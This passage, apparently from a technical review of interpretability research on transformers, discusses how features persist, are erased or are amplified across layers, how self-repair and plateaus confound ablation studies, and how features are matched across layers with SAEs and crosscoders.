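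The norm (length) of the residual stream vector usually increases with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this happens because adding a layer's update lengthens the stream whenever the two point partly in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model.

Because every block reads the normalised stream, a contribution that nobody touches looks smaller and smaller to the blocks above it. After twenty layers at 4.5%, its relative size is

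1 / 1.045²⁰ ≈ 0.41

The norm's growth rate varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth per layer of 7.7% for Gemma-2-2B, 11.1% for GPT-2 small and 32.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over five layers, a fixed contribution would keep 80% of its relative size in GPT-2 XL, 69% in Gemma, 59% in GPT-2 small and 24% in Qwen. The Gemma and Qwen rates may not hold across all layers, because at those rates each model would reach its reported total growth in only five or six layers. In some other models, the norm falls in the later layers.

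A model may learn to write larger outputs in later layers because normalisation makes old information hard to delete. To cancel a contribution, a block has to write its exact negative, but the block's input is the normalised stream, which doesn't preserve the contribution's actual size. Writing new information slightly larger than the old is easier. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs do grow at about the same rate as the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds a different pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. Early contributions should lose their relative size more slowly in those layers.

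When the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, a contribution loses about 4% of its relative size at each layer. That is too slow to explain the steepest declines in the previous section. The norm would have to grow by 54% per layer to produce the 35% loss per layer in the vision transformer. Growth alone also can't easily explain the falling edge counts in Geneformer, because Cohen's d stays the same when every change shrinks by the same factor.

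### Later layers amplify some features and erase others

A contribution has to become 2.4 times as large in absolute terms to keep its relative size over twenty layers of GPT-2 XL. Later layers can enlarge it by reading the feature and writing more of it.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the direction each MLP neuron reads with the direction it writes. A neuron can strengthen what it detects if the two directions are nearly the same, and weaken it if they are nearly opposite. Across 12 models, strengthening neurons dominate the early-middle layers, and later layers tend more towards weakening. The researchers argue that the strengthening neurons fill out the model's representation of a concept, an early step in recalling a fact. Their method uses only the weights, so it shows which neurons can strengthen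 or weaken a feature but doesn't measure how much a given feature grows during a run.

Erasure has been easier to observe directly. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) tracks how much of the output of one first-layer attention head remains in the residual stream after each later block of a 4-layer transformer. Several later heads consistently remove that output. This confirmed, in one small model, the deletion that Elhage and colleagues had suspected from neuron weights.

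Ablation can understate a feature's reach when a later head erases what the feature wrote. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit in its direction, and a later head reads it and writes −0.9, leaving 0.1 in the residual stream. If a researcher ablates the feature, the head has nothing to erase and writes nothing, so the stream holds 0. The difference above the head is only 0.1, and the feature's reach seems to end there. If the researcher instead holds the head's output at −0.9 during the ablation, the stream holds −0.9, and the difference is the full 1 unit.

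An erased feature may still have influenced the layers between it and the erasing head, which could read it at full strength. Erasure also makes direct logit attribution misleading. This method multiplies a component's output by the model's final weights to estimate its effect on each token. It attributes an effect on the answer to the early head and an opposite effect to the erasing heads, even though the two cancel before the end of the model.

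### Other components compensate for the loss

Erasure also accounts for one form of self-repair. When the feature disappears, a component that had been opposing it stops doing so, which offsets some of the loss before it reaches the output. Researchers first described this kind of compensation as a reaction to damage and named it the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to normalisation and part to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier head. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In 2026, researchers tried to determine whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or were already active.

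*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding dormant backups. The method removes the main components for a task, then ablates each of the others in turn and ranks them by how much their importance has grown. On the Mary-and-John task from the previous section, it recovers the backup heads that earlier researchers documented in GPT-2. The paper also proves that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component irrelevant to the task.

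Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers did not simply delete these core neurons. They set them to a series of values, or doses λ, where λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = −1 is the value from the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much other directions, mostly in later layers, contributed to the verdict. The contribution E follows a straight line:

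E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 directions the core neurons can reach, 68 have a slope that differs reliably from zero. Fifty-two of these have negative slopes and counteract the core neurons, while 16 have positive slopes and reinforce them, which is amplification measured in a running model. The 52 to 16 split does not describe models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues examined only directions whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

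The two accounts can be reconciled. Take a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the component's contribution is zero, so ablating it has no effect and it looks dormant. At λ = 0, its contribution is 0.5 and it looks like a newly activated backup, even though its connection to the core neurons hasn't changed. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit follow this kind of linear relationship, all with negative slopes. The other three may need another explanation, and the true-or-false experiments cover only one task at one token.

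How much of a loss do these responses make up? Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split it into parts on the Mary-and-John task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and measured the model's preference for it over the wrong one, in logits. Their accounting is exact:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. Release is the reduction in how much other heads, which normally lower the name's score, lower it after the ablation. Backup is the net change in everything else, and the last term comes from the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation.

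The amount of repair depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared how six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data, respond to a deficit of 0.5 logits. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the repair came to about 0.55 logits, so the model preferred the right name slightly more after losing the heads than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits of damage remained. One reason is that the small model has about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the large one. The OPT family of models shows the same trend.

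In an ablation study, heads with the same direct contribution would therefore appear slightly harmful in one model and important in the other. If the trend extends to features and other tasks, ablation should underestimate importance less in larger models. So far the evidence comes only from attention heads on a single task. It measures repair at the output and doesn't show at which layers the ablation's effect shrinks.

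### Small changes can disappear below a threshold

The product of Jacobians predicts that doubling a small change doubles its effect at every later layer. This prediction often fails for larger changes. A typical activity vector is surrounded by a plateau, a region in which changes to the vector hardly affect the model's later activity. Beyond the plateau's edge, the effect rises steeply. The plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, which suggests that each successive layer absorbs some of a small change.

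Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where the plateau ends. They rotated the stream's activity vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction by a growing angle and read the result at the second-to-last layer. They kept the vector's length constant so that changes in its size at layer 2 could not affect the comparison. For each direction, they noted the angle at which the response crossed a set threshold.

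The experiment tests a prediction about superposition: since features that share dimensions interfere with one another, a model should suppress small, meaningless mixtures while letting real features through. For a change with parts v₁ and v₂ along two feature directions, the researchers modelled the response as

response = F( w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ )

where F is some function and the weights w allow one direction to be more sensitive than the other. If p is 2 and the weights are equal, only the overall size of the change matters. If p is above 2, a change along one feature has more effect than a change of the same size split between the two.

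They obtained candidate features by subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from that on a matched set, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Across six models, p was about 2.3 for these directions, lower but still above 2 for directions from an SAE, and close to 2 for random directions. The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive features, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one of them to cross the threshold, which is about 5% larger at p = 2.3. Individual directions vary far more in sensitivity, by a factor of up to about 70 in their effect on the output probabilities, so a change's direction can greatly affect how far it reaches.

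This complicates measuring reach with either ablation or steering. Removing a weakly active feature may leave the stream on the plateau, while strengthening the same feature may push the stream off it. Removal can also have the larger effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites earlier work in which removing an SAE feature harmed the model's performance much more than doubling it did.

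The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found seem to contradict a threshold, but differences between the experiments could explain them. Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons between values that the model regularly uses to tell true statements from false ones, and such a change may be large enough to leave the plateau at once. They also averaged over hundreds of prompts, and the average could be close to a straight line even if each prompt had a sharp threshold at a different dose.

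A plateau can look like self-repair, since an ablation has little effect in both cases. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) separates the two in a vision model by comparing each ablation with random changes of the same size at the same place. On a plateau, the random changes would have equally little effect. The paper finds that the compensation depends on what the ablated block computed, not only on the size of the change. Few ablation studies of language-model features include this control, although it needs no new tools.

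### Attention carries the effect to other tokens

All the mechanisms so far change an effect at one token position. The Jacobian account also covers effects that attention carries to later positions, if the matrix runs between tokens as well as layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define K(τ) as the matrix that turns a small change at layer ℓ and token t into the resulting change at the final layer and token t + τ. In their simplest model, the effect along a given direction scales as

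e^(Tχ + τμ)

where T is the number of layers left, χ is the rate of growth per layer and μ is the rate of growth per token. A negative rate means decay. An effect can therefore last through many layers and fade within a few tokens, or do the reverse. With χ = 0.05 and μ = −0.5, an effect crossing ten layers grows by 65% with depth, but three tokens later only 37% of its starting size is left.

The theory explains how the Jacobian lens behaves. This tool from Anthropic averages these matrices over many texts and later tokens to find directions that influence what a model goes on to write. Ostrow and colleagues show that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow with depth, stay steady from token to token and work the same way in different contexts. A feature for a document's topic might meet all three conditions, but one for the current word's grammatical role would probably not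 stay steady from token to token, so the lens could miss it even if it strongly affected the next token. The researchers tested the theory on a mathematical filter and a toy transformer trained on artificial sequences, so their results don't yet show how common each kind of direction is in a large language model.

Noël found that features in earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B kept more of their effect three tokens later, which fits the idea that an effect needs layers in which to spread. The measurements don't show whether the effect at the original token fell as it spread. Attention copies information without removing it from its source, so a decline at the feature's own token needs another cause, such as erasure or the growth of the residual stream. To find out how much of an apparent decline is movement to later tokens, a researcher would have to record the change at every later token and layer,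 then repeat the run with attention to the feature's token blocked. This problem doesn't arise at the last token of a prompt, because the forward pass has no later tokens to receive the information.

### Why a small ablation effect does not mean a feature was unused

All of these mechanisms except amplification can make a feature look unimportant in an ablation even though the model uses it. Khemais proves that this can also happen without any of them, because ablation tests a narrower claim than researchers often use it to test.

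Ablating a feature can leave a model's answer unchanged even when the model uses that feature and there is no self-repair. Activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, can reveal the feature's effect in such a case. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two features' contributions is positive and "no" when it is negative. On prompt A, each feature contributes 1, so the sum is 2 and the answer is "yes". On prompt B, each contributes −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is "no". Ablating either feature on prompt B leaves −0.5, and the answer is still "no". Replacing that feature's contribution with its value from prompt A gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer changes to "yes".

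Ablation measures a feature's level on the current prompt, while patching measures the difference between two prompts. The two methods differ most when the feature is inactive. If a feature for deception is inactive because the user asked a harmless question, ablating it has no effect, even though the model's answer may depend on the feature staying inactive. Khemais found a similar gap in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of a single MLP changed the answer 85% of the time, but the model still answered 57% of the prompts correctly after the weights that produce that output were ablated.

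A continuous measure such as the change in logits would have shown the loss of 0.5 in the example, which is a reason to report logits as well as changed answers. It would not have revealed the silent feature. To find that, a researcher has to activate the feature at a strength it reaches on real text and check whether later layers respond.

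## Do later layers build on what earlier layers compute?

In a long computation, a feature's contribution must persist in the residual stream, and later layers must read it and compute something new from it. Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for this dependence between layers in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by removing whole layers, rather than single features, and recording how this changed what later layers wrote.

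### Skipping a layer

Write c(ℓ) for everything layer ℓ adds to the residual stream, its attention and MLP outputs together. The researchers run a prompt normally and record c(ℓ) for every layer. They then run it again but skip layer s, so that the stream passes that point unchanged, and record the new contributions c′(ℓ). The effect of layer s on a later layer ℓ is the relative change

effect(s → ℓ) = ‖c(ℓ) − c′(ℓ)‖ / ‖c(ℓ)‖

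where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If layer 30 normally writes (3, 4), which has length 5, and writes (3, 1) when layer 10 is missing, the difference has length 3 and the effect is 0.6. The formula compares only what layer 30 writes. A missing contribution that merely persists in the stream therefore does not count as an effect, as it could in the Geneformer experiments.

Csordás and colleagues also used two variants. In the future-token version, they skip the layer only up to a chosen token and measure only at the tokens after it. The effect has to travel through attention, so this tests whether a layer's results are useful later in the text. In the local version, they subtract layer s's contribution from the input of one later layer and recompute only that layer. This measures a direct effect, while the other versions measure total effects. In every version they report the largest value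 over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases when a deep computation needs it.

Most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changes much of what later layers write, while skipping one in the second half changes little of it, although both alter the model's output probabilities by about the same amount. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. Skipping them has almost no effect at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Noël found the same pattern for single features in Gemma-2-2B, where late features had almost no influence three tokens later. The local version shows scattered pairs of layers with strong direct effects, including some pairs that are far apart.

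Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and two smaller Qwen 3 models behave similarly. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly depend on what the layers below them computed at previous tokens, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. From that layer on, all the earlier layers seem to matter.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran related tests while models wrote out their answers, again on ten GSM8K questions. They skipped a layer either throughout or only while the model processed the prompt. In the prompt-only version, the layer works normally during the answer, so any effect must come from its missing output at the prompt's tokens. Skipping middle layers caused the largest changes in both versions, and they report the same overall pattern in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.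 Such comparisons are reliable only if both runs continue with the same words, because after a different word the later layers process different text.

### What changes near the middle

Csordás and colleagues also used the cosine to compare the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B it starts near zero, becomes mostly positive, then mostly negative until the middle of the model, where it turns sharply positive. They interpret negative values as layers erasing features and positive values as layers strengthening them. The sharp turn to positive values happens at about the depth where the layers' contributions shrink relative to the stream and the logit lens's predictions start to match the model's final prediction.

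This seems to conflict with Gerstner and Schütze's finding that later layers have more neurons that weaken what they read. Both findings could be right, because a few large directions can dominate the cosine. A layer might strengthen those while its neurons weaken many smaller ones. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine also misses new features when a layer erases or strengthens old ones at the same time.

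The second half of a model may mainly refine the probabilities of the next token, but this refinement can include choosing the answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed four models through multiple-choice questions with a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In the first half, the valid options, such as A to D, rose to the top of the ranking. The models chose between them later. The researchers then copied the last token's activity from a question about sentiment into a run on a general-knowledge question. When they copied it in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it in late layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". So the set of possible answers is fixed by about the middle, while the answer itself may still be open.

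### The depth score and its blind spots

If a model solves a problem in steps within one forward pass, each step has to happen in a later layer than the one it depends on. Problems with more steps should then make later layers more important. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

Here e(ℓ) is the average effect that skipping layer ℓ has on the layers above it, measured at later tokens. Suppose e(ℓ) is 5, 3 and 2 at layers 10, 20 and 30, and zero at every other layer. Then d = (50 + 60 + 60)/10 = 17. If a harder problem raised e(30) to 6, d would rise to 290/14, or about 20.7.

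They computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and on MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts together. With 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts (hops). Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result. They also replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to find the layer after which that token no longer mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens, including those for the later steps, stopped mattering at about the middle of the model. From this they infer that models process everything with a fixed circuit rather than splitting a problem into sub-problems and combining the results.

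The measurements support a narrower conclusion, partly because they use each layer's maximum effect across tokens. If layer 30 has a strong effect at one token in 200 on easy problems and at 50 in 200 on hard ones, its maximum is the same for both, so the depth score doesn't change. Using maxima strengthens the other main finding, since a low maximum means that a late layer had little effect at any token tested. But ten or twenty prompts could easily miss rare cases where the layer has a strong effect.

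The depth score also leaves out composition at a single token, because it skips layers at earlier tokens and measures the effect at later ones. If layer 15 computes an intermediate result at the last token of a question and layer 18 uses it there, the score will largely miss that step.

A third problem is that a layer's output combines many features, so measuring the whole layer can hide the loss of one. Suppose a layer writes 100 features, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The layer's output then has length √100 = 10. If skipping an earlier layer removes one of those features entirely, the measured effect is only 1/10 = 0.1. This looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the missing feature might determine the answer.

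Skipping a layer may also exaggerate how much later layers depend on it. The next layer receives an input unlike any in training, and part of its response may be due to that unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of what the skipped layer computed. Layers in the second half add less relative to the residual stream, so skipping one is a smaller disturbance, which could partly explain the contrast between the two halves. Random changes of matched size, like those in the vision-model study of self-repair, would help separate the effects of disturbance from dependence on the skipped layer.

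### Sub-results that later layers use

There is direct evidence that models combine intermediate results across layers. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as one in which a conference runs from January to March, "the same time as between May" and another month. To answer July, the model has to work out that January and March are two months apart, then add two months to May.

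The researchers varied all three months and recorded the activity at the last token for every combination. They then split this activity into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three together. The part for the first two months, A and B, is

h(A, B) = (average over all third months C) − (overall mean) − (part for A alone) − (part for B alone)

and the three-way part is what remains after they subtract the overall mean and every smaller part. In the middle layers, h(A, B) is organised by the gap between the months. The three-way part has no clear structure until layer 18 of 32, where it becomes organised by the answer.

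Ablating h(A, B) did the most damage around layers 15 to 17, and ablating the three-way part did the most damage from about layer 18. Ablating h(A, B) at layer 15 also stopped the three-way part from emerging later, as expected if the model computes the answer from the gap. The corresponding parts for the other two pairs of months are just as orderly, but ablating them had little effect. Arora and colleagues reproduced the results in six other models. Other researchers have found two-step factual recall in attribution graphs.

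This contradicts the inference that models do not compose sub-results, at least for this task. It fits the evidence for a change around the middle of the model, because both steps happen near there. They also happen at the last token, where the depth score would largely miss them.

How many layers can work together in this way? Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured what a group of adjacent layers produces only when all of them are present. For layers i and j, this joint effect is layer j's output with layer i present, minus its output with layer i absent. For three layers, they run every subset and compute

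U = F(123) − [F(12) + F(13) + F(23)] + [F(1) + F(2) + F(3)] − F(none)

where F is the stream after the listed layers alone. Suppose the stream is a single number starting at 0, layers 1 and 2 each add 1, and layer 3 adds 5 only if the total has reached 2. Then U = 7 − (2 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 5, which is exactly the part that needs all three layers.

In seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, the joint effect grew during training relative to the size of the last layer's actual output. The ratio rose from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80 for pairs, and from at most 0.07 to 0.37–1.40 for groups of six. In Pythia-410M, the strongest joint effects developed in a band of fairly early layers, which agrees with the skipping experiments.

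The ratio can exceed 1 because it is not a share of the output. For six layers, the calculation adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's output, many from unnatural inputs, so part of the total may reflect disruption caused by those inputs. Kim and Lim show that the model's predictions depend on the joint effect. Deleting it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than deleting a random direction of the same size in all 35 comparisons. But deleting a random direction does fairly little harm, so a stricter control would be to delete an equally large piece of the layer's ordinary output.

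### Does the depth a model uses depend on the input?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of the Csordás study on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three methods to locate the mid-network change on tasks of increasing difficulty: everyday reasoning (HellaSwag), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and contest maths (AIME). These are their results for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose 48 layers are numbered from 0.

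| Sign of the change | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns from negative to positive | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Logit lens reaches half its maximum distance from the final prediction | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Top five tokens overlap by more than 30% with the final top five | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that harder problems do not use more layers, but their data leave some room for doubt. In five of the six models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the cosine turns three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, although it usually turns no later on contest problems than on GSM8K. The choice of measure matters far more than the task and moves the change by as much as 18 layers in the table. They also describe their logit-lens measures as somewhat unstable.

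Csordás and colleagues also found no increase in depth in versions of the models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Those models probably gain from using more tokens rather than from doing more within each forward pass. Larger models have more layers before the change, but those layers make up a roughly constant share of the total. This fits with what they found when they trained linear maps to predict the activity of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

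Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, controlled difficulty better by using short stories about families in which the model has to combine between two and ten relationships and answer with a single word. In several of the larger models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

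The evidence from pretrained models is limited, partly because many of them did badly on the long stories. It became clearer when Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The retrained models used more layers for harder stories, but they lost their general language ability and failed on chains longer than those in training. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B made only a marginal difference. A standard transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage this.

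*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reports that harder problems benefit from, and often require, running some layers more than once, which adds depth beyond a normal run. But trying more arrangements of layers also raises the chance that one happens to produce the right answer, so the result does not show how much depth the normal run uses.

The amount of computation can vary between inputs even if its depth does not. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) represent ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as graphs whose edges are individual attention and MLP contributions and residual connections. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges. The researchers start at the last token in the last layer and work backwards, always adding the edge that contributes the largest share of its node's input.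 They then switch off all the edges they haven't added and compare the prediction with the full model's.

As the graph grows from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, the error falls steeply, and most of the added edges come from early layers. About 0.1% of the edges is enough to recover the most likely token. Beyond 1%, where the graph reproduces 40% to 60% of the probability, further edges come mostly from late layers, and each improves the prediction only slightly. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that these late contributions are relatively independent of one another, much as the skipping experiments indicate. The graph needs more edges when the model is less certain about an input.

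The order in which layers enter the graph is partly a result of the method. The residual stream grows with depth, so a search that favours large vectors will follow it down to the early layers first. The accuracy of the small graphs is better evidence because the researchers tested it by running the models.

### Other training methods and architectures

Weak dependence between late layers also appears in protein models, whose tokens are mostly amino acids. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the skipping experiment on 26 of these models from seven families. Many of them learn by filling in hidden tokens and can attend in both directions, so they lack the order from earlier to later tokens that the original test requires. For these, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions and measured the effect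 at the hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

In nearly all the families, skipping late layers had little effect on the layers after them. In the ESM2 family, this pattern is stronger in larger models, and in the 15-billion-parameter version many layers in the second half have little influence. In the models that attend in both directions, a group of early layers also has weak effects. In ESM3, which learns from protein structure and function as well as sequence, the weakest effects are mainly in the earliest layers. The training method may also matter for text. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) finds that in LLaDA, a language model that fills in hidden tokens over several rounds, the layers one can most safely skip are mainly in the first 40% to 60% of the model.

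How much later layers build on earlier ones depends heavily on the design of the residual stream. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with ten designs on the same data and applied the Csordás skipping measure to 32-layer versions with about 400 million parameters. They left out the effects of skipping the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every design, and counted the pairs of layers with an effect above 0.45. About 1% of pairs exceeded that threshold in the standard design, compared with 7% with hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several that the model mixes, and 16% with full attention residuals, which let each layer draw directly on the output of any earlier one.

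In those two designs, later layers depend more on one another, so features might take part in longer chains than they do in Llama. Two recent large models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, use related designs, but Wang and colleagues did not test them. In their experiments, modified versions of both designs that are more practical at large scale lost some of the benefit of extra depth.

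## Does a feature keep its direction and meaning as it passes through the layers?

Suppose layer 5 writes a feature, and layer 15 contains a feature with the same meaning. The original feature may still be in the residual stream, in the same direction. A layer in between may have read it and written a new one in another direction. Or later layers may have computed the feature independently from other information, such as earlier tokens. A probe trained at layer 5 will work at layer 15 only if the direction has stayed much the same. Ablating the layer-5 feature will remove the later one only if later layers did not compute it independently.

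To study this question, some researchers compare the SAE dictionaries of different layers, while others change the activity at one layer and trace the effect through later layers.

### Pairing features across layers

SAEs trained at different layers number their features independently, so feature 812 at layer 10 has nothing to do with feature 812 at layer 11. An early method for pairing them, SAE Match, comes from Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*. It searches for the one-to-one pairing π that makes the directions in each pair as similar as possible:

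minimise Σ ‖ d(i) at layer A − d(π(i)) at layer B ‖²

The method first multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation threshold. The thresholds grow with the norm of the residual stream, so this scales the directions to match the actual activations.

Balagansky and colleagues applied the method to the published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. A language model then compared written descriptions of the paired features and scored each pair from 1 (different) to 3 (same). For features from layers 10, 12 and 20, the score fell gradually with distance but remained significant for about five layers. Chaining the pairings of neighbouring layers worked over short distances, but over longer ones the results drifted away from the direct pairing.

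Below layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The researchers suspect that the SAEs are the cause, because the number of features active at a typical token varies from 59 to 141 across the first five layers. But from layer 5 to layer 10 that number stays between 68 and 77, much as it does in later layers, so its variation can't be the whole explanation. The early layers may really change features more than later layers do. Fernando and Guitchounts found that early layers heavily transform a small change, although they studied other models.

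Balagansky and colleagues also tested the pairing by skipping a layer and predicting its output. They encoded the activity with one layer's SAE, moved each feature's strength to its partner, and decoded with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm. However, passing on the first SAE's reconstruction without any pairing predicted the next layer's activity about as well, and better in the early layers. The test therefore mainly shows that neighbouring layers have similar activity.

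Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they found the most similar direction, by cosine similarity, in the stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A feature with a close match only in the earlier stream was probably carried through the layer. A feature with a close match only in the attention or MLP output is probably new, and one with both kinds of match was probably modified by the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of active features that appear to be carried through rises from about layer 16, and the share that appear to come from the MLP alone falls after layer 18, so later layers seem to create fewer new features.

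Both methods assume that a feature with the same meaning keeps a similar direction. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead compares where features activate. The method collects the tokens at which each feature is strongest, looks up the model's activity vectors for those tokens in one shared layer, and calculates how far one feature's set of vectors would have to move to match the other's. Two features that respond to the same kinds of text are close by this measure even if their directions are at right angles.

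Cao and colleagues sampled 100 pairs for each comparison and asked a language model whether the two features had similar meanings. The table gives the share of pairs the model judged similar.

| Layers compared | Optimal transport | Cosine of directions | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2 small, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-2 small, 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
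| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% | 8% |

In GPT-2, about two-thirds of features have a similar feature in the next layer, but fewer than a quarter have one six layers later. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, where neighbouring layers share most of their content. The Gemma SAEs read the MLP outputs, which contain only what each layer adds. In Gemma, feature directions rarely match even between neighbouring layers, but 59% of features have a counterpart that responds to similar text. Successive MLPs may therefore often represent the same things in different directions.

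The size of that gap is uncertain, because the scoring favours optimal transport. The method pairs features by the text that activates them, and the judge compared captions written from the same kind of evidence. Some pairs would also count as similar by chance, for example if both features respond to common punctuation. The Gemma figures are about the same across 25 layers as across 13, so they may already have fallen to the level expected by chance.

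### One feature for many layers

A crosscoder avoids pairing by training one dictionary on many layers at once. As Barez and colleagues describe it, each layer has its own encoder E and decoder D, but all layers share one set of feature strengths a. Leaving out constant terms:

a = f( E(1) · x(1) + … + E(L) · x(L) )

x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ) · a

A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength at each token, with most strengths set to zero, and a separate direction in every layer. The length of a feature's direction vector in a layer shows how strongly the feature appears there, and the angle between its directions in two layers shows how far it has turned. Cross-layer transcoders also merge features that repeat across layers, but they predict MLP outputs from earlier activity.

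The 2024 study that introduced crosscoders found features that appear strongly in most layers while their directions drift from one layer to the next. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, gives two possible explanations for this. Several layers may build the feature together, or one layer may form it and later layers amplify it.

How many layers a crosscoder feature covers also depends on the training. *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span layers. Its remedy includes hiding random layers during training, which pushes features to draw on several layers because a feature that relies on only one reconstructs the activity poorly when that layer is hidden. This may uncover features that the standard method misses, but the number of layers a feature covers then partly reflects this training pressure and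 isn't a direct measurement of reach.

### Why matched features need not be connected

Suppose a layer-3 feature and a layer-9 feature both respond to the word "Paris". The layer-3 feature may cause the layer-9 feature to activate, or each may respond independently to information in the token's starting vector. If they respond independently, their activity matches perfectly, but removing the layer-3 feature doesn't change the layer-9 feature.

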